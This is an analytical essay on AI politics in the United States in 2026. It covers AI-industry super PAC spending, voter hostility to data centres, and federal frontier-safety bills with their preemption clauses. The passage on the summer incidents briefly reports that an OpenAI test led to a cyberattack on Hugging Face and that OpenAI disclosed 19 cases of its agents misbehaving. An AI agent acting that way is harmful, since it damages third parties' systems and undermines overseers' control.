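Research on campaigns gives some reason to doubt that the money changed how people voted. In the best-known review, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign would contact, usually by mail, phone or a visit, and then compared those voters' choice of candidate with that of the other voters. The best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes changed opinions at first, but the change had faded by the time people voted.

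Kalla and Broockman explain this partly by party loyalty. When one candidate is a Republican and the other a Democrat, most voters already know what they need to know, so an extra leaflet adds little. They did find effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. If they are right, Leading the Future was sensible to spend mostly in primaries, and its losses in November are weak evidence of what its money can do there.

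The review offers less evidence on television, where super PACs spend much of their money, because few of the experiments tested it. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, found that an advantage in advertising wins votes, and more of them in races for Congress than for president. The effects are small enough to matter mainly in very close elections. Graham lost by more than four points, and Flint by nearly six.

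Finding out whether AI money helped or hurt candidates would require comparing its recipients with similar candidates who got none. Citation Needed's *Elections* allows a crude version of this comparison because it lists races where AI companies and executives gave directly to candidates but no AI super PAC spent anything. Two House Republicans on that list who held vulnerable seats, Mike Lawler of New York and Zach Nunn of Iowa, also lost. Two cases can't settle the question, but they fit the view that a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whatever the super PACs did.

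The industry's defeats in November should therefore only slightly change a person's opinion on whether the window for safeguards is closing. Suppose, for illustration, that in a strong Democratic year the industry had a 75% chance of losing most of its competitive races if the window is closing, and an 85% chance if it is open. Someone who started at 50% for a closing window would end at 47%. A year in which Republicans did well would have been a better test for the defenders of safeguards, and a year with no wave would have been better still.

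### What money buys in safe seats

Spending on a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it can create gratitude and perhaps access. Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get more access in another experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors.

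The parallel is imperfect because access doesn't guarantee influence and a super PAC can't legally give to candidates. AI companies and their executives also make direct gifts, which are closer to what the experiment tested. Citation Needed records $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both hold safe seats, but as party leaders they help decide which bills reach a vote, and Butler and Miller's findings from three states suggest that lobbying has much of its effect at that stage.

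### The industry's own account

Leading the Future has not conceded that its approach failed. After the election it promised a "multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 would show who really cares. Its position has some merit, because the network was barely a year old, it still has more than $20 million, and most of its candidates in safe seats will be voting on AI bills from January. Its backers can also fairly say that they are doing openly what their opponents do, and that a single national rule is a reasonable goal.

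Others in the industry were gloomier. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His company wanted to distance itself from Brockman's donations, which gave him a motive to say so, but the remark is still striking from the head of a frontier developer. Hashim and Irwin argue that the network misjudged the voters, and that no amount of super PAC money can overcome their wish for regulation. This goes too far, because voters can want regulation in general and still not notice when Congress weakens a particular bill. On the other side, Carson said of Public First, "We showed our might", although four of the five Republicans it backed in contested races had just lost.

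### Politicians who think twice

The money could work by frightening people who never become targets, so election results may not be the right measure of its effect. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), White said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that the groups were mainly sending a message to other candidates. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide to write a bill about something other than AI, whether or not the money had decided the race.

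Cost limits the threat. Leading the Future has enough money left for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores, and the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. But most of them run in much cheaper races, where a few hundred thousand dollars would be alarming, and none can know in advance whom the network will target. Meta's committees are better placed than Leading the Future to make this kind of threat because they work in state elections.

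Legislators' fear of the AI industry's election spending is evidently not overwhelming, since New York and Illinois both enacted frontier safety laws after Leading the Future launched. That fear may have contributed to the shift from broad state bills to narrower ones, but cautious governors or sincere changes of mind could also explain it.

Comparing legislators who are retiring with those who are seeking reelection could help separate these explanations. If super PACs are deterring legislators, the retiring ones should sponsor stricter bills.

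Candidates can also be afraid to accept the AI industry's help. Guardrails Alliance wants to encourage that fear by making AI money "politically toxic", and Andrews gave the group an example in South Carolina. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia made an issue of AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his state Senate campaign, Axios reported, and won. He says he will keep working on AI policy there.

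## Does public hostility to AI give safeguards leverage?

Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2023, but it did not become a major election issue until 2026, and then mostly because of the data centres that run it. This hostility gives politicians a reason not to side openly with the industry. So far it has done more to stop data centre construction than to bring about binding rules for frontier developers.

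### Public attention and business power

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers the best-known theory of when companies get their way in a democracy. Culpepper studied the rules on who may buy and control companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter enormously to managers but hardly at all to voters. Politicians had little reason to master these rules, so they deferred to managers, who knew them well and had lobbyists to press their case. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to these advantages, "not campaign donations". His main finding, stated in the last chapter, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

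His contrasting case is executive pay, which voters do notice. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) summarises a Swiss example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers earned even when they failed. Campaigners forced a referendum on "fat-cat salaries", and 67.9% of voters backed them in 2013 despite opposition from business.

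Applied to AI, the theory predicts that companies will do best on details few people follow, such as what counts as a reportable incident, and worst on questions many people argue about. The record loosely fits this prediction. California's legislators cut the audits from SB 53 and narrowed its definition of an incident in late amendments that few voters are likely to have heard of. The moratorium failed after it had drawn wide public attention, though in that case the industry also had the harder job of changing the law.

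If Culpepper is right, money matters less than the closing-window argument implies. More money would help the industry little on the issues voters are watching, though it could still help on all the others.

Business can also win fights that draw wide public attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss companies helped defeat an inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country, and how German banks got European capital rules loosened by persuading other businesses and unions that the rules threatened credit for small firms. British companies gave similar warnings before the Brexit referendum and lost. The AI industry now warns that regulation will help China.

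### What Americans think of AI

In the summer of 2023, the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. When Pew repeated the question in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited. General concern hardly changed while the states and Congress fought over SB 1047, SB 53 and the moratorium.

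In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. The questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved since 2023, but that result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

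*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is the subject of the industry's favourite warning. But these results show less support for safeguards than they seem to, because nearly anyone can agree that people should control AI without having a view on audits or fines for developers.

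### Do people vote on it?

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) distinguishes between which policies voters want and how much they care about them. If voters want a rule but consider the subject minor, a politician may decide the rule isn't worth a fight with a powerful lobby. SB 1047 fits this description, since most Californians in the fairest poll supported the bill but Newsom vetoed it.

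AI mattered more to voters by November 2026, but estimates of how much more depend on the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). But when NBC asked in October for the most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Healthcare and the war with Iran also ranked near the top in Gallup's October survey (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

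These results are compatible because a voter can call half a dozen issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. Reason adds that many people dislike data centres because they expect higher electricity prices, so some of the many voters who named the cost of living may also be angry about data centres. Even 3% is more than most people would have expected in 2024.

It is less clear whether the issue changed many votes. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine *Reason* suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats had little to gain by attacking them. Candidates who were already struggling may also have been more likely to try the message. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre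 in their own area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

All of these questions were about data centres, or about AI and data centres together, and none measured whether anyone would change their vote over a law on frontier developers. An election was also a poor way to express such a view. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (a booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety and on regulation but far apart on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Voters who wanted stricter rules for developers therefore couldn't get them just by switching party, and they seem to have known it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

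### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. By Stanciuc's count, voters went against the data centres in 40 of them (Reason counts 39). The one exception in Stanciuc's count was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Some measures were much stronger than others. In Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, Conneaut and three other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five more approved outright bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several of the seven votes in Illinois were only advisory. A Wisconsin community now requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also recalled the mayor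 and two city commissioners who had backed it.

A score of 40 out of 41 slightly overstates the national mood, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, and Gallup had found in May that about 7 in 10 adults did.

The issue also figured in much larger races. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won. The results that night had many other causes, as did the losses of the industry's own candidates.

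An order issued in Texas during the campaign is better evidence of leverage than any of the election results. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. Abbott was a Republican, and his state had welcomed data centres, but his challenger, Gina Hinojosa, was campaigning for a moratorium on building them. Abbott still lost, but his order suggests that a governor under electoral pressure will act against the industry before the vote.

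Companies have reason to care about this hostility, since Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. But the restrictions concern land, water, electricity and tax, so a frontier developer could satisfy them all without testing a model. Hinojosa wants her moratorium to last until Texas passes laws on water, power, air and property rights. James Talarico, the state's new Democratic senator, wants to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

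### How the anger could reach frontier developers

Those who expect public hostility to AI to give safeguards leverage can cite Pepper Culpepper's account of how reforms pass. He argues that outrage gets politicians' attention, and people who have promoted a particular reform for years then get it passed. He told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that almost every reform he and Taeku Lee examined for their book on corporate scandals happened this way. The reform need not match the grievance closely. A review of the book in Prospect gives the example of the European Union's data protection law, which came out much stronger than had seemed possible before Edward Snowden's leaks. Snowden had exposed spying by governments, but the law also put heavy duties on companies.

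Experimental evidence also shows that one company's misconduct can increase support for regulating a whole industry. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and later gave some of them news coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, reading the coverage made people angrier, raised their support for regulating technology companies and made the subject more important to them. People who came to care more were also more willing to take political action. However, the experiment was about social media, and it can't show that legislators would respond.

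Supporters of frontier safeguards are well placed to use such a moment. California, New York and Illinois have already written laws that other states could copy, and the coalition against the 2025 moratorium is a precedent for working with people who care mainly about other things.

### How it could stop short of them

On the other hand, public hostility may give safeguards little leverage, because each of these grievances has a simpler remedy. A town can ban a data centre it doesn't want, and parents worried about chatbots can get a law on chatbots. The politician who delivers the remedy gets the credit, and voters who have won on the issue that angered them may stop paying attention. In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper stresses that public attention is finite, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time.

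Opponents of state AI laws can also accept those on popular subjects while trying to override the rest. When Trump asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI laws, he told them to exempt state rules on child safety and data centres. Such a bill could displace SB 53 and the Illinois audit rules while keeping the laws that angry voters care about most. The five-year moratorium deal was an earlier attempt at this, and a better-drafted bill might succeed.

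Governments elsewhere have publicly attacked some businesses while quietly accommodating others. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary denounced foreign banks and taxed them heavily, but it kept making quiet deals with German carmakers, whose factories the economy depended on. An American politician could similarly campaign against data centres while leaving the rules on AI developers to a few committee members and lobbyists.

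The timing of the state laws favours this more pessimistic view. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law in late 2025, when data centres were only starting to become a national issue, so public anger on the scale of 2026 can't explain either law. Illinois passed its audit requirement after public opinion had turned, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, so it doesn't show that voters can force a rule on unwilling developers. WYSU reported in July that efforts to pass AI legislation in Congress had stalled despite wide agreement that some was needed.

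Public hostility has therefore done more to help supporters of safeguards block bills than pass them. It makes an unpopular bill like the moratorium harder to pass and makes it politically riskier to be seen as the industry's friend. There is little sign yet that it can get a new legal duty passed over the opposition of frontier developers. The 2027 state legislative sessions will be a better test, especially if a newly elected opponent of data centres also sponsors a frontier safety bill.

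### Whether the attention will last

Scandals make it too embarrassing for legislators to side with lobbyists, "at least temporarily", in Prospect's phrase. Anger about data centres may last longer than most, because electricity bills arrive every month and the buildings are hard to miss. Some research cited by Culpepper, Lee and Shandler has found that the issues people consider personally important change slowly, while those they consider important to the nation shift with the news. If so, a nearby data centre will hold people's attention better than the remote danger of a model escaping control. Concern about frontier models probably depends more on new incidents, and there were several in 2026.

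Many decisions about AI already get little public attention, such as rule-writing at New York's new office and the choice of auditors in Illinois, so companies don't have to wait for the attention to fade. Culpepper told Kempf that Americans particularly resent the secrecy agreements that stop local governments from revealing who is behind a data centre, which suggests that some companies had already tried to keep their projects quiet.

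AI companies also lobby between elections. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). If Culpepper's theory holds, this money should achieve more per dollar than the super PACs' spending did.

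But the AI industry is less united than the managers Culpepper first studied. He noted in 2021 that when companies stop acting together, a government can play them off against one another, as Britain did with its large banks after the financial crisis. Frontier developers already disagree in public about regulation. Quiet bargaining doesn't always favour business, and strong Danish unions have done well out of it. Safety researchers have the kind of technical knowledge that officials defer to, so they might win arguments over an auditing rule even if they could never make it an election issue. But they would need to take part in the bargaining, and the companies can afford to send more people.

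## Why did Washington turn toward oversight in 2026 without passing a law?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with greater cyber capabilities than any before it. Within about two months, the administration, which had spent the winter attacking state AI laws, was setting up reviews of new models. Members of Congress then wrote some of the most demanding federal AI bills so far, but none had become law by early December. The president still opposed regulation, the negotiators could not agree on how far to go, and the election left them few days to keep negotiating.

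### From Mythos to voluntary reviews

Bullock writes that the administration had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security before Mythos was announced. The announcement changed several senior officials' minds, probably because a model that can break into computer systems also threatens the government's own networks. Some officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and even considered requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Altman had proposed something similar in 2023, but called the idea disastrous two years later.

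The order Trump signed around the start of June was much milder. Its title was "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). Developers may share frontier models with the government before release, and the National Security Agency leads the evaluation of what they could do in a cyberattack. Companies can legally decline, so the order is not a binding safeguard. It was still a notable step for a president who had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office.

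Outsiders can't yet tell how well the reviews work. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the White House described the framework in general terms to a handful of companies in August but published no details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Keeping test results secret makes sense, since a list of a model's best attacks would help attackers, but there is less reason to hide who takes part or what happens when a model does badly.

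The administration also acted much more harshly on 12 June, when its use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw another model, Fable 5. Bullock concluded that Congress needed to write a proper procedure, because officials were improvising with powers meant for other purposes.

### The incidents of the summer

In July, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation by his subcommittee, sent Altman 16 questions and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". OpenAI also disclosed other cases. According to Fortune, by 16 October it had published 19 in which its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had misbehaved, most of them from May or June.

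Then in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the warning had jolted some members of Congress before they returned from summer recess.

### The Great American AI Act

Alarm over Mythos led to the first serious bill. Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that Mythos's capabilities had helped persuade her. On 4 June, they and two more members from each party published a draft, the Great American AI Act.

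The draft is 269 pages long and covers much besides frontier models. One section, for example, requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI is a substantial factor. The rules for frontier developers copy the state transparency laws closely, in places almost word for word, but go further in several ways:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the federal AI Safety Institute, would get $100 million a year and the power to regulate.
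- Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months. The auditor would judge whether their precautions were adequate, as well as whether they had followed the law.
- The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the safety frameworks that developers publish. It could therefore reject one as thin as xAI's, which California has no realistic way to do.
- Developers would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody had been hurt.

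The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that the state laws might be stricter in some cases, because they don't clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day.

Bullock found two weaknesses in these provisions. If an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate, the provisions did not clearly require the developer to improve them. The whistleblower section protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, although a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both.

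### What the draft would have taken from the states

In exchange, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have enforced general laws and laws on how people deploy and use AI. This restriction was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which also covered rules on the use of AI.

Readers of the clause disagreed about what it covered. Roll Call describes a document from Trahan's office that listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another on watermarks. According to the document, the bill would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but the draft made no distinction between federalizing and preempting them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's law would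 survive, though the sponsor's list is probably the better guide.

Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly than the sponsors did. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to reason from similar statutes, and in those cases they have looked at what a state law does rather than how its authors worded it. Federal law once stopped California from regulating slaughterhouses, so the state banned the sale of meat from pigs treated in ways it considered inhumane. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court ruled against the state because the sales ban worked as a command to the slaughterhouses. (California won its later pork case, in 2023, because that dispute didn't involve a federal statute of this kind.)

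By the same reasoning, a state's chatbot law regulates development if a company can obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace both Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act and Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's.

### Was the bargain worth it?

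Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He argued in its favour that a competent regulator takes a long time to build. AI may threaten national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to deal with such a threat, and it should start now because it can't acquire the technical skill in a few months. This is a reason to hurry even if the industry gains no more political power.

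Bullock's main objection is about future state laws. For three years, states would have been unable to regulate AI development, just when he expects growing risks to make stronger laws politically possible. Congress might also leave its 2026 framework in place long after it had become inadequate, because federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones. The closing-window argument predicts that supporters of safeguards will lose leverage, but Bullock expects them to gain it in the states, and he doesn't want Congress to give it away. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

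Defenders of the draft can answer that its preemption would have expired unless the industry persuaded Congress to renew it. That is some protection, but Congress often renews such measures. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which supporters of the 2025 moratorium often cited as a precedent, began in 1998 as a three-year ban on certain state taxes. Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

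The sponsors argued that the federal government should set frontier safety standards and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Trahan said the draft would hold the most powerful systems accountable "without smothering American innovation". She and Obernolte also argued that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. The fate of Biden's testing order, which had no Republican support, suggests they have a point.

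Many safety advocates opposed the preemption anyway. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

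Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". That overlooks the draft's audits for catastrophic risk, though they would do little for a parent worried about a chatbot. Under the draft, child-safety groups would lose state laws they cared about in exchange for federal rules that mattered mostly to other people. This was a political mistake as well as a questionable policy, because those groups had helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium.

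### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), met several of these objections. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors. One of them, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said it focused only on the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

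The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements for the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
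| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; pass it to an outside auditor for a yearly compliance check |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Let a licensed auditor assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough |

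A start-up that spends billions of investors' money but earns only $100 million would count as large. It would be exempt from most duties under the state laws, which set their threshold at $500 million in revenue.

A very large developer's precautions would be good enough if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws sets such a safety standard. The standard is vague because auditors have no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. The summary also describes a duty to undergo the assessment, but no explicit duty to pass it.

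The bill's strongest provision deals with emergencies. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by finding a risk again. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation could cost $10 million a day. Newsom vetoed a different version of this power in 2024, and Hochul took one out of New York's law in 2025.

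This procedure would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders but put a great deal of trust in one official. In July that official was Howard Lutnick, whom Bullock describes as generally sceptical of AI safety concerns.

Some details of the FRONTIER Act favour the auditors and the companies. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, notes that licensed auditors would get broad immunity from lawsuits, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill would also exempt their assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. Bullock thinks that in Illinois, only the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to discourage this through its power to license auditors.

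The new preemption clause was much closer to the one-for-one trade that Bullock wanted. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would spare general laws, rules on deployment and use, and laws that protect minors, so most of the Texas, Colorado and Idaho laws that worried Bullock would probably survive. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the word "new" makes it unclear whether those laws would lapse or whether states could keep them but not expand them. The summary mentions no expiry date, so the preemption was now narrower but possibly permanent.

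Meanwhile, states kept passing laws that such a clause might override. By September, Newsom had signed SB 813, under which a California agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz and John Thune. Thune's involvement mattered because, as majority leader, he largely controlled what the Senate voted on. The effort began before Coxon's resignation, although LaCasse describes the bill as largely a response to it. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar had already promised on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess.

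The negotiators didn't publish their text, but they were considering a duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Republican leaders in the Senate were now discussing a national duty of care like the one at the core of SB 1047, the California bill that the state's Democratic governor had vetoed two years earlier.

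OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to pass a safety law. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that "The AI policy window is open, for now", and that the company intended to use it. OpenAI may have been alarmed by its own models. It may also have wanted a law soon because it expected worse terms from a Democratic Congress.

Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reports that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. We can't count this as the industry blocking a safeguard without knowing whether Anthropic wanted a stricter bill or a milder one. It does show that disagreements with a single frontier developer could hold up an agreement among senior senators.

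The talks soon ran into trouble. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

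*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Among other senators, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Mark Warner had introduced a bill to test frontier models before release.

### Why no bill reached a vote

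House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The majority party's leaders decide which bills the whole House debates, and they had little reason to choose a frontier safety bill. Obernolte and Trahan were fairly junior, and neither seemed to have the backing of their party's leaders when they published their draft. Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), so a vote would have forced Republicans to choose between the president and worried voters just before an election.

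The House did pass a bill on data centres on 16 September, the Associated Press reported. It would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Voters could see that problem on their electricity bills. The measure placed no duties on anyone who trains an AI model.

Lack of time made a law harder to pass. On 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball (2026), *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Marsha Blackburn wanted some of that time for a package that combined children's online safety, protection for performers and preemption of state AI laws. She and Cruz met Trump on 20 July but left without his endorsement. The two chambers also disagreed about whether the children's bill should put a duty of care on online platforms. The Senate had passed an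 earlier version of that bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to try to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill required an AI "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. Kennedy thought a broader bill was impossible before the election, and probably also in the lame duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), which reported his plan, was about this shortage of time, not about companies gaining the power to block laws.

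Ordinary obstacles are enough to explain why Congress passed nothing. In the disputes that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, policy rarely changed within two years when the administration defended it, and the FRONTIER Act had existed for less than five months. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of no federal law by December was 97% if the window is closing and 92% if it is open. Someone who initially put the chance that the window is closing at 50% would raise it to only about 51% after seeing no law pass.

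### Floor preemption after the election

After Democrats won the House, Trahan increased her demands. On 19 November she published a new summary of the bill that called for floor preemption, which would let states keep their stricter laws, Broadband Breakfast reports.

| Proposal | How long preemption lasts | State laws it would displace | What it offers in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years, then five in the compromise | Most laws aimed specifically at AI | No federal safeguards |
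| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three years | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, including the three frontier safety laws | Transparency, incident reports, audits and federal rule-making |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No limit stated | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unpublished | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
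| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | No limit reported | Only laws weaker than the federal one | A national minimum |

After 2025, the proposals required much smaller concessions from supporters of safeguards. Under the moratorium, supporters would have lost most state AI laws and gained nothing in return, whereas under Trahan's latest proposal they would give up very little. This is moderate evidence that their leverage was rising. The evidence would be stronger if one of the better offers had become law, since legislators can propose a generous bill without having the votes to pass it.

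Floor preemption also requires somebody to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York's 72-hour deadline would plainly survive. But a state might require more frequent audits but allow less qualified auditors, and a court would then have to decide whether its law protected people better.

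The greater difficulty with Trahan's proposal is political. It is better for the states than the June draft, but it may be harder to enact. Companies want preemption so that they can follow one set of rules, and a floor would let every state keep adding stricter ones. OpenAI and the Republicans who favoured the earlier bargain might therefore see little reason to accept it. Democrats will control the House from January, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass.

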